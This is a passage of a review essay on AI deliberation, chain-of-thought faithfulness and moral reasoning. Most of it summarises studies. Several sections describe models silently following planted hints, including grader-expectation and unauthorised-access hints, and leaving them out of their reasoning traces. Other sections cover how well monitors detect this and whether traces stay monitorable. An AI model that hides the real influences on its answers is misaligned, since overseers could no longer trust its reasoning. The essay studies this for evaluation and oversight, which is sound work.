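| Agreement on options | −0.01 | +0.10 |

Only the models' increase in agreement on considerations was statistically significant. Flechtner suggests that models adjust their considerations to fit their policy preferences, while people do the reverse. The figures don't really support this, because a better fit between considerations and preferences would have raised the DRI.

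The instructions may explain more, because they required each agent to stick to its viewpoint in both the surveys and the discussion. An agent that changed its ranking after hearing a good argument would have been disobeying them. The groups were also more polarised than the assemblies they imitated, since each viewpoint got one agent however many people held it. On energy policy, for example, one agent represented a single participant and another represented fourteen.

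In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) found that agents with assigned characters were similarly hard to persuade. Twelve agents played the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Seventeen of eighteen runs ended without a verdict. The agents cited at least six of the eight pieces of evidence in every run, but the number of citations did not predict vote changes. A coder who gave credit for mentioning evidence would therefore have scored these juries well. Telling the agents to keep an open mind tripled the number of vote changes with Llama 4 Scout but had no effect with GPT-4o. Each version of the experiment had only three runs, and both models are now old.

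### Can the index suit a model?

Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) gave the DRI survey to 54 models individually and compared their results with those of 526 people from 24 deliberations. According to Flechtner's summary, the models' average DRI score was 0.18 and the people's was 0.34, and the people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. The people consistently outperformed 23 of the models and scored about the same as the other 31. Newer models and those trained to reason at length did not do systematically better.

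The comparison favoured the people, who had already deliberated, while the models had not taken part in a discussion or read a transcript. In Flechtner's twelve assemblies, deliberation raised the human DRI by about 0.10, so it could account for much of the 0.16 gap. The study is better evidence about how models answer such surveys unaided than about how well they deliberate.

The DRI may also mean something different for a model than for a person. A resident who ranks the options for a bridge may have to drive across it and help pay for it. A model has no such stake, and its ranking may not express a preference in the usual sense. Veri and Niemeyer, who helped develop the index, warn in *Triage Against the Machine* against treating advances in computing as a victory over human reason, particularly in political deliberation.

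Flechtner concedes that the DRI records a pattern in the answers and can't show what reasoning produced it, but argues that the pattern is a minimum requirement. If a group of models doesn't produce it under favourable conditions, there is no reason to believe that the group deliberates, though a group that does produce it may only be imitating deliberation. This is a good argument against letting models stand in for citizens, since a stand-in should connect reasons to choices as the citizens would. It is weaker as an argument against asking models for advice, because advice can be sound even if the adviser has no stake in the matter.

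### Discussions with a right answer

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) avoided the problem of stakes by asking questions with checkable answers. They used three small models from different companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google, GPT-5-nano from OpenAI and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages, typically about seven words long, until they agreed on an answer, for up to ten rounds.

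To find out whether discussion added anything, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared each group's agreed answer with the plain average of its members' first answers. The effect size in the table is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements across groups.

| Task | Material | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many disks are in a jar | 14 photographs | 0.40 |
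| Judging whether a conference accepted a paper | 100 papers | 0.25 |
| Detecting hidden misbehaviour by an AI agent | 25 cases of misbehaviour | 0.30 |
| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup | 44 group winners and matches | 0.29 |

Discussion beat averaging in all four tasks. If the improvements follow a bell curve, effects of this size mean that discussion gave the better answer in about 60% to 66% of groups. In the jar task, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5.

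Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also report effect sizes between 3 and 7 for larger crowds, but these come from comparing thousands of random samples drawn from the same answers. Such samples differ little from one another, so even a modest improvement produces a large effect size. The figures in the table are a better guide to what one discussion achieves.

The World Cup forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a real-money betting market. The models had only the team names and their training, which ended before the tournament draw. But 44 events is a small sample, and some of the gain over averaging could come from greater confidence in favourites. The market's favourites won 35 of the 44 events, so raising their probabilities would usually have improved a group's Brier score without any new information about the teams.

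Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups of three copies of the same model on two of the tasks, the jars and the conference papers. Discussion brought these groups no significant improvement in either task. They had the same extra time and second look at the question as the mixed groups, so these can't explain why the mixed groups improved.

Reconsidering an answer can help in other cases. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had pairs of different models exchange feedback once on questions about cultural norms. The models became more accurate than they were alone in 19 of 21 settings, by 7 percentage points on average. But both models did better with feedback than by reviewing their own answers in only 9 settings. The pair's final answer, with another model settling disagreements, was better than self-review in 20.

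The gain in mixed groups may also have little to do with the reasons the models give one another. One model was usually much better than the other two, and it beat the group when it worked alone on the jars, the papers and the football. A group can therefore do better than its average member just by moving towards its best member's answers. On the disks, seeing one another's estimates without discussion helped the models less than discussion did, so the messages must have contained something useful, perhaps a sign of which model to trust.

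Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that discussion is valuable because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. Google's model was best on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's was best on the papers. The argument is persuasive for a new kind of question, but someone with solved examples could test the models on them and use only the best one.

### Good talk and good answers

Flechtner measured the quality of the discussion and found little gain in coherence. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found a gain in accuracy, but they did not measure the quality of the discussion. Their models would probably have scored badly on the Discourse Quality Index, because seven words are enough to give a reason, such as "five layers of forty, so about 200", but not to value a counterargument or appeal to the common good.

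The two results are compatible because the jar task has a correct answer, while the choice of a bridge depends partly on values. Most of Flechtner's groups also consisted of copies of a single model, and such groups gained nothing from discussing the jars either. Comparing the DRI gains of the mixed groups with those of the copies could show whether using copies matters.

Research on people suggests measuring how much of each member's knowledge reaches the others. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, did this for models discussing moral disputes and news stories. They gave each agent some of the facts and an initial position, then tracked which facts still appeared in any agent's messages. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the important facts no longer appeared, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could communicate. On news stories, GPT-4.1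 agents stopped mentioning 68% of the important facts in open discussion, but only 19% over three rounds without contact. The agents' positions also converged as they mentioned fewer of the facts.

Groups can leave a fact out of their last messages because everybody already knows it, so the losses don't necessarily mean that the groups ignored the facts. Wan and colleagues therefore also tested groups on moral disputes that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19% of these wrong. Some of the errors may have another cause, since the single model might also misjudge some of these disputes if it tried again.

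Groups that mixed models from three companies kept 60% of the important facts in the news stories, compared with 36% for groups that mixed OpenAI models. The three-company groups seem to have kept more mainly because they included models that keep more, rather than because they were diverse. In open discussion, groups made up only of Gemini 3 kept 65%, and groups made up only of Qwen 3.5 kept 72%.

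*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) came closer to connecting the quality of a discussion with its result. Models had to work out who was who in logic puzzles where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Discussion in teams of three raised the share of fully solved puzzles from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. Initial disagreement was linked to better final answers.

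An LLM judge rated the soundness of the arguments from 1 to 4. Models that followed the well-rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90% of the time, while the rates for those that didn't were mostly below 55%. This link is partly built into a logic puzzle, because a sound argument leads to the right answer. The outcome also depended on the models hearing the arguments. When most of the team was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34% of the time, but the weaker Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time in one of the teams. A group can therefore hear a sound argument without any model changing its answer, and scoring only the arguments would not detect this.

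### A study that would join the two

An easy first step would be to score existing discussions. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues have 1,241 discussions in which the models reached agreement on a question with a known answer. Researchers could grade these transcripts for justification, respect and attention to counterarguments, then check whether groups with higher scores improved more on their first answers. The messages are very short, however, which leaves the scores little room to vary.

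A better study would let models from different companies write at normal length and give each model some facts that the others lack. It would use questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a new bus lane will shorten journeys. Judges who don't know the answer would grade the discussion and count how many private facts the models shared. The models would also fill in a DRI survey, to test whether the more coherent groups are more often right.

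Each group should discuss the same question many times, so that differences between questions and models can't produce a correlation between deliberation scores and improvement in accuracy. If that correlation were 0.2, about 200 discussions would be enough to detect it four times out of five. To test whether better deliberation causes the improvement, researchers could tell a random half of the groups to justify every claim and answer every objection. If those groups' scores rose but their accuracy didn't, the instructions would only have made the models sound more deliberative.

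## Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A speaker can give excellent reasons that played no part in the decision. Suppose a councillor votes to close Mill Street to cars and cites children's safety, but really wants less noise outside her own house. A grader who sees only the speech gives it high marks. The grader will then expect her to support closing an equally dangerous street across town, but she may well vote against it.

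Her stated reasons are unfaithful because they did not produce her vote. The Discourse Quality Index deliberately leaves out sincerity, but anyone using a score to predict conduct needs the stated reasons to be the real ones most of the time. Suppose predictions from stated reasons are right 90% of the time when the reasons are real and 50% when they aren't. If the reasons are real in 90% of speeches, the predictions will be right 86% of the time. If they are real in only 40%, the predictions will be right 66% of the time.

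*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, so a checklist of its contents can't measure faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something that might influence the decision, see whether the decision changes, and compare the result with the explanation.

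### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) examines whether people can accurately report the reasons for their choices. In one study, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

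In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide.

People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. A description of the messy crib made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students who read the extract without it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer the causes of their decisions from general ideas about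 what would plausibly cause them, rather than observing the causes, and are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. If so, a grader who rewards plausible reasons relies on the same general ideas as the speaker and can't correct the speaker's mistakes.

The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter were no better than the participants'. Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The stocking study also doesn't show which shoppers were wrong about themselves, since about a quarter would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had no effect.

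*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to observe. A shopper who said she chose the right-hand pair because it felt softer may have been honestly reporting a real feeling, even if the pair's position caused it. Her explanation would still mislead anyone who used it to predict her choice after the researchers rearranged the table.

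### Explaining a choice that nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

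Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, they detected at most 26%. Some explanations could only apply to the rejected face, such as a preference for dark hair from someone who had picked the blonde woman. Others still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the photograph they had been handed showed a solemn face.

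Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. Explanations of choices that people had not made scored the same as explanations of real choices, so scoring explanations by their content would not tell the two apart here, even with reliable graders.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the experiment with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to investments and pensions. It reports that in earlier work many people missed the swap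 even when researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social effects.

Most of these choices had low stakes, and people may never have formed clear reasons for them. The participants also gave their reasons after choosing. A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, much like a person thinking aloud, so the trace can at least help produce the decision.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a trace as follows:

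1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers C.
2. They ask again and add a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A.
3. If the model now answers A, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. A page of chemistry that never refers to the professor counts as unfaithful.

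The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version in 2023. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, and the feature changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. One such feature was a pattern in the positions of the answers, so the result closely parallels the stockings experiment.

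Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, and these describe the hint's influence more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. In the same year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint and reported lower overall rates, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

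Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. An LLM judge found that 69.7% of the traces in these cases acknowledged the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table gives the rates for the five kinds of hint that changed enough answers to compare.

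| What the hint claims | Strict judge | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

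Both columns describe the same traces. The strict judge counted a trace only if it depended on the hint. The lenient grader counted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", and three LLMs judged the rest. Almost every trace mentions the professor, but according to the strict judge, only about half relied on the professor to reach the answer. A trace can therefore mention the real influence and still misrepresent how much it mattered.

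Rates from different studies are hard to compare for this reason. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), searching only for set phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%, between the strict judge's 69.7% and the lenient grader's 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study but 39% and 59% elsewhere. Young's hints were also more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, which may have made models more likely to discuss them.

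Where a reader looks also matters. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the trace only | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

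Anyone who grades only the final answer will therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. But the figures for traces may be too high, because the word lists include common words such as "source" and "consistent", which a trace of several thousand words could contain by chance.

Models also give unfaithful explanations when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases in which a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, and then that the second is longer. Reasoning models did this less often but were still not entirely faithful.

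### The models of 2026

Anthropic reported for several 2025 models that the hint test no longer worked well, because the models had largely stopped following hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), a project that used an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reran the test on thirty models and found that all of them still followed hints. Among the Claude models, Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them about as often or more often, and rarely mentioned them.

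The result for GPT-5.6 needs some caution because OpenAI shows only a summary of the model's trace, which could omit a hint that the full trace discusses. Anthropic and Google also show only summaries for their newest models.

All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is spurious, because models sometimes solve a question without help on a second attempt, and the test then wrongly counts the right hint as a hidden influence. The gap was still 19 points after the project dropped every question that a model had ever solved unaided. One likely explanation is that a model that knows the right answer can construct a sound argument for it, whereas a wrong answer is hard to defend without citing the hint. If so, the traces that omit a hint the model used will tend to be the ones whose steps look best to a grader.

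The project also failed to reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1. In its tests, R1 followed wrong hints far less often and acknowledged them far more often than Chen and colleagues had reported. The choice of judge model explains part of the difference in acknowledgement. Claude 3 Opus, which dates from about the time of the original study, gave a rate close to the published one, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher rate for the same traces.

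Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied the influence of a user's own opinions, which is closer to everyday use. They gave 15 open-weight models two-sided questions, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with signs of which side the user favoured. These signs were either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and they appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's files. They counted a trace as faithful only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

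Every model recorded this decision in its traces less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same words came from the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

Some of the unacknowledged tailoring may be coincidence. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's preference, but with only two sides to choose from, many would match by chance. In those cases, there is no tailoring to acknowledge in the trace. Coincidences probably make up a larger share of the matches when the preference has less influence on the model, so they could also explain part of the gap between tools and users.

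### Incomplete but informative

The hint test is strict because a trace fails if it leaves out one influence, even if the rest is accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A model's computation runs in parallel across a large network, so any account in ordinary sentences must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

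This is a fair objection to treating an omission as a lie. But how much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to predict. A doctor's notes can leave out the weather without misleading anyone, but if they leave out a payment from the drug's maker, a reader will wrongly expect the doctor to prescribe the same drug without the payment.

A hint that a model doesn't mention may also affect its written reasoning. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that hidden information tips the model's choices as it writes, so the text is plausible and checking it for logical holes is unlikely to expose the hint's influence. The post also argues that such nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but not a complex scheme, because the model would have to work that out in writing.

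The evaluation organisation METR tested a similar idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can use a clue like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is no reason to expect the clue to appear in the trace. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required doing a calculation or solving a riddle. METR attached them to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue.

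METR accepted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 would pass even if it falsely attributes the numbers to a dream. Of 21,272 attempts in which the models could not use the clue without writing, only three plausibly failed this standard. When METR instead required the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The traces were therefore a good record of the calculation, but less reliable about where the numbers came from.

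Dhoot (2026), in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, found the same contrast between easy and hard hints in 11 newer models. With easy hints, models silently gave the hinted answer more often than they would have by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hard hints, which required calculation, the excess was never more than 5 points, and models that followed the hints did the calculation openly. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable or unwilling to decode the hard hints, so the result doesn't prove that they are more honest about hard tasks.

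Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models had to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even on tasks that a model could do without writing out its work, it concealed its use of the hint less than 30% of the time. This openness is encouraging, but it is a tendency that further training could change.

### Predicting behaviour from a trace

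For prediction, the more direct test is whether a reader of the trace can tell what influenced the answer. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and 96.2% of the cases where it hadn't. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was simple enough to use without writing anything about it.

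These rates would still produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of those 100 answers and about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR also used a prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made the models discuss the clues more.

Gema and colleagues got much weaker results for opinions. They had GPT-5.6-Luna score how far each answer had been adapted to the user's preference, and measured how often an answer that followed the preference scored higher than one that did not. Guessing would give 50%. Luna reached 71% to 73% when given the conversation, the trace and the answer. Removing the trace lowered this by only 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference came from the user, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.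 The trace helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini slightly more, by 2 to 3 points in every condition.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A right answer to a mathematics problem needs a derivation, so if the trace doesn't contain one, the reader knows the answer came from somewhere else. But a model can write a plausible case for either side of a refugee debate, so the reader sees no gap in the reasoning. Coincidental matches also limited how well any reader of the opinion traces could do. Whether a question had a provable answer or called for judgment also affected how well groups pooled their knowledge and how reliably judges graded reasoning.

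### Longer traces and larger models

Longer traces aren't reliably more faithful. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, and Young found no consistent relation between length and faithfulness across 12 models. But Zaman and Srivastava found that models mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger reasoning budget.

Gema and colleagues compared each model with itself at different effort settings, which controls for differences between models. When gpt-oss-120b went from medium to high effort, the share of answers with unacknowledged tailoring fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. Raising DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum effort had no detectable effect. Longer reasoning therefore helps some models, and a developer would have to test each model to find out whether it does.

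The effect of model size depends on which part of faithfulness researchers measure. In Young's study, the number of parameters a model used for each word explained only 7% of the variation in how often models acknowledged hints. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models are more likely to follow the steps they write, independently of their later training. The two findings are compatible, since a model can follow every written step to its answer and still leave out the hint that made it choose those steps.

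Larger models can also do more without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the length of the tasks leading models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year. Reasoning traces are most informative for tasks that a model can't do without them, and each year there are fewer such tasks of a given length.

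## Do models that reason well about right and wrong act well?

Many AI models now work as agents that send messages, edit files and run programs, often with nobody watching. People who rely on them want to know whether a model that argues well about right and wrong will also behave well. In humans the correlation is weak, at about 0.20. Researchers have measured models' moral reasoning and conduct in some detail, but mostly in separate studies.

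### Grading a moral argument

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, has the most detailed scoring scheme. In about 59% of the dilemmas, a person asks the model for advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, the model has to decide how to act, for example as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

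These dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, so the scheme grades the reasoning rather than the choice. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each list. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (slightly important) to 3 (critically important), or from −1 to −3 if it describes a fault. A trace satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. The score, from 0 to 100, is the satisfied criteria's share of the total weight.

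Suppose a model sorts the email of the school on Mill Street. It comes across a message in which the crossing warden tells a friend that his eyesight is failing. Should the model tell the head teacher? Here is an invented trace, with an invented rubric that is much shorter than a real one:

> Children cross here every morning, and a warden who can't see the traffic could get one of them killed. But he wrote to a friend in confidence, and my job is only to sort the mail. I'll write to him first and ask him to have his eyes tested this week.

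| Criterion | Aspect of reasoning | Weight | Does the trace do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the danger to the children | Identifying | 3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Recognises that the message is private | Identifying | 3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why one concern outweighs the other | Logical process | 3 | No | 0 of 3 |
| Gives its reasons before its conclusion | Clear process | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
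| Proposes a practical next step | Helpful outcome | 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Suggests showing the message to the parents | Harmless outcome | −2 | No | 2 of 2 |

The trace gets 11 of 14 points, or 79%. It loses three because the model names both concerns but never weighs them against each other. An equally careful trace that ended with a report to the head teacher could get the same score, and so could this trace if the model then wrote to nobody.

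The scoring is deliberately neutral between conclusions. Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite choices in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets had almost the same average score. This neutrality suits a test of reasoning about hard cases, but it also means that a reader can't use the score to predict which option a model will choose.

### What a high score goes with

An LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, applied the criteria to the traces of fourteen models from 2025. It agreed reasonably well with human experts, with an F1 of at least 0.76 for each model and type of dilemma tested.

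| Aspect of reasoning | Average share of criteria satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
| Clear process | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Logical process (weighing considerations) | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

The models were good at avoiding harmful advice and worst at weighing one consideration against another. Some of the differences between models may be artificial, because the judge usually saw only summaries of closed models' reasoning traces. The closed models include Google's Gemini models, which scored lowest on most of these aspects.

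In each of the five model families with more than one size, a small or middle-sized model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models have to write out steps that large ones can take without writing, and a longer text meets more criteria. When they penalised length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

The scores correlated only weakly with performance in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and with popularity among users. These correlations all lay between −0.25 and 0.22. Fourteen models are too few to establish that there is no relation, since a true correlation of 0.6 could still produce an observed one of 0.2. Models with better-scored traces also did not reliably give better-scored final answers. That correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 with the penalty for length, and neither was statistically significant. Since trace scores did not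 reliably predict the quality of a model's answers, there is little reason to trust them to predict its actions.

### Strict criteria or poor reasoning?

The low scores may be due more to the rubrics than to the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the experts had. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in the experts' lists, although the same models' answers to the dilemmas had scored only 68 to 72. Part of this improvement comes from the change of task, since a model can include everything in a list but has to be selective in an essay.

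Zhu and Lazar then found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Under that rule, a criterion for the warden's case could require an answer to discuss the consequences for him, but not to mention his pension specifically. After two models rewrote the criteria that broke the rule, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

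More general criteria are easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise, and the rise doesn't prove that the reasoning was good all along. On the rewritten rubrics, all thirteen models scored within 7.6 points of one another. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A score that nearly every model can achieve will not predict which ones behave badly, just as the clinical reasoning scale stopped being informative once almost every response got full marks.

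### The same story, told differently

A model's moral verdict should not depend on irrelevant details of how someone asks for it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. The researchers then changed either the story or how they asked the question.

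| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A remark that favours or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| The story retold without the forum's jargon, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing orders | 22.5% |
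| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the verdicts no more than asking the same question again did. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Moving the instructions also changed about a quarter, even though it added no information about the quarrel.

One narrator questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. A reader could defend that change, since a narrator who shows no doubt may be more overbearing than one who does. A verdict that depends on where the instructions are placed is harder to defend.

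The last three rows probably make ordinary verdicts look less stable than they are. They come from a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, which overrepresents stories in which models blame both sides or neither, and those verdicts are the least stable. The 55% is also less reliable because a model sorted the free-form advice into the five categories, and it agreed only moderately with human readers.

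Still, one of the shifts is too large for sorting errors to explain. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when asked for a verdict, but in 9% when given only the story, to which they mostly responded with sympathy and practical advice. A model that makes a strict moral judgment when asked directly may therefore never express it while doing something else.

### Checking and appearing to check

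Written reasoning hardly made verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 69% of cases when it reasoned at length and in 68% when it did not. For DeepSeek's models, the figures were 61% with reasoning and 59% without.

To see why, van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 traces from three reasoning models. An LLM judge looked for two things:

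- **Early commitment.** The trace leans towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before it has considered both parties. The judge ignored any opening summary of the story, because many traces begin with a long one and would otherwise seem to decide late.
- **Verification.** The trace tests its own view, for example by making the best case for the person it is about to blame, or by asking whether it would judge the other party by the same rule. The judge called this strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict, and weak if it was only a gesture, such as a "but wait" that leads nowhere.

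| Model | Early commitment | Strong verification | Weak verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.1% | 21.5% | 64.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 14.0% | 72.0% |
| All three | 58.3% | 28.4% | 57.1% |

So most traces contained what looked like checking, but in two cases out of three it was for show. All three models would score about the same on a rubric that gives credit for reconsidering. The distinction between strong and weak is also the hardest to apply. The judge agreed with human readers less on it (kappa 0.58) than on early commitment (0.71).

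Models that did more genuine checking did not clearly give steadier verdicts either. Claude did strong verification more than twice as often as R1, but its verdicts changed almost as often, at 18.3% against 18.7%. QwQ-32B changed its verdicts most often, at 22.9%, yet it kept the same verdict under all three sets of instructions slightly more often than R1 did.

Models gave less stable answers on stories where they checked more. A model's answer stayed the same under all three sets of instructions on 76% of the stories where it never checked, and on 38% of those where it always did. Hard stories probably cause both the checking and the changes in answer, just as financial analysts expressed more doubt about companies that were hard to analyze. These figures come from a separate count that found checking in 46% of the traces, compared with 86% in the table, so the measured amount of checking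 depends heavily on how the judge defines it.

### The facsimile problem

A model learns from a great deal of human moral argument, so it could produce moral reasoning that sounds thoughtful without understanding why the considerations matter. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call this the facsimile problem. They name two other difficulties: moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with the context, and a model used all over the world has to serve people with different moral outlooks.

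Imitation matters for prediction because it may fail where the model has nothing similar to imitate. UAB, a co-author's university, quotes the paper as arguing that proof of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Nobody can test every situation in which a model might have to allocate organs for transplant, but knowing that it responds to the right considerations gives some reason to trust it in a situation nobody has tested.

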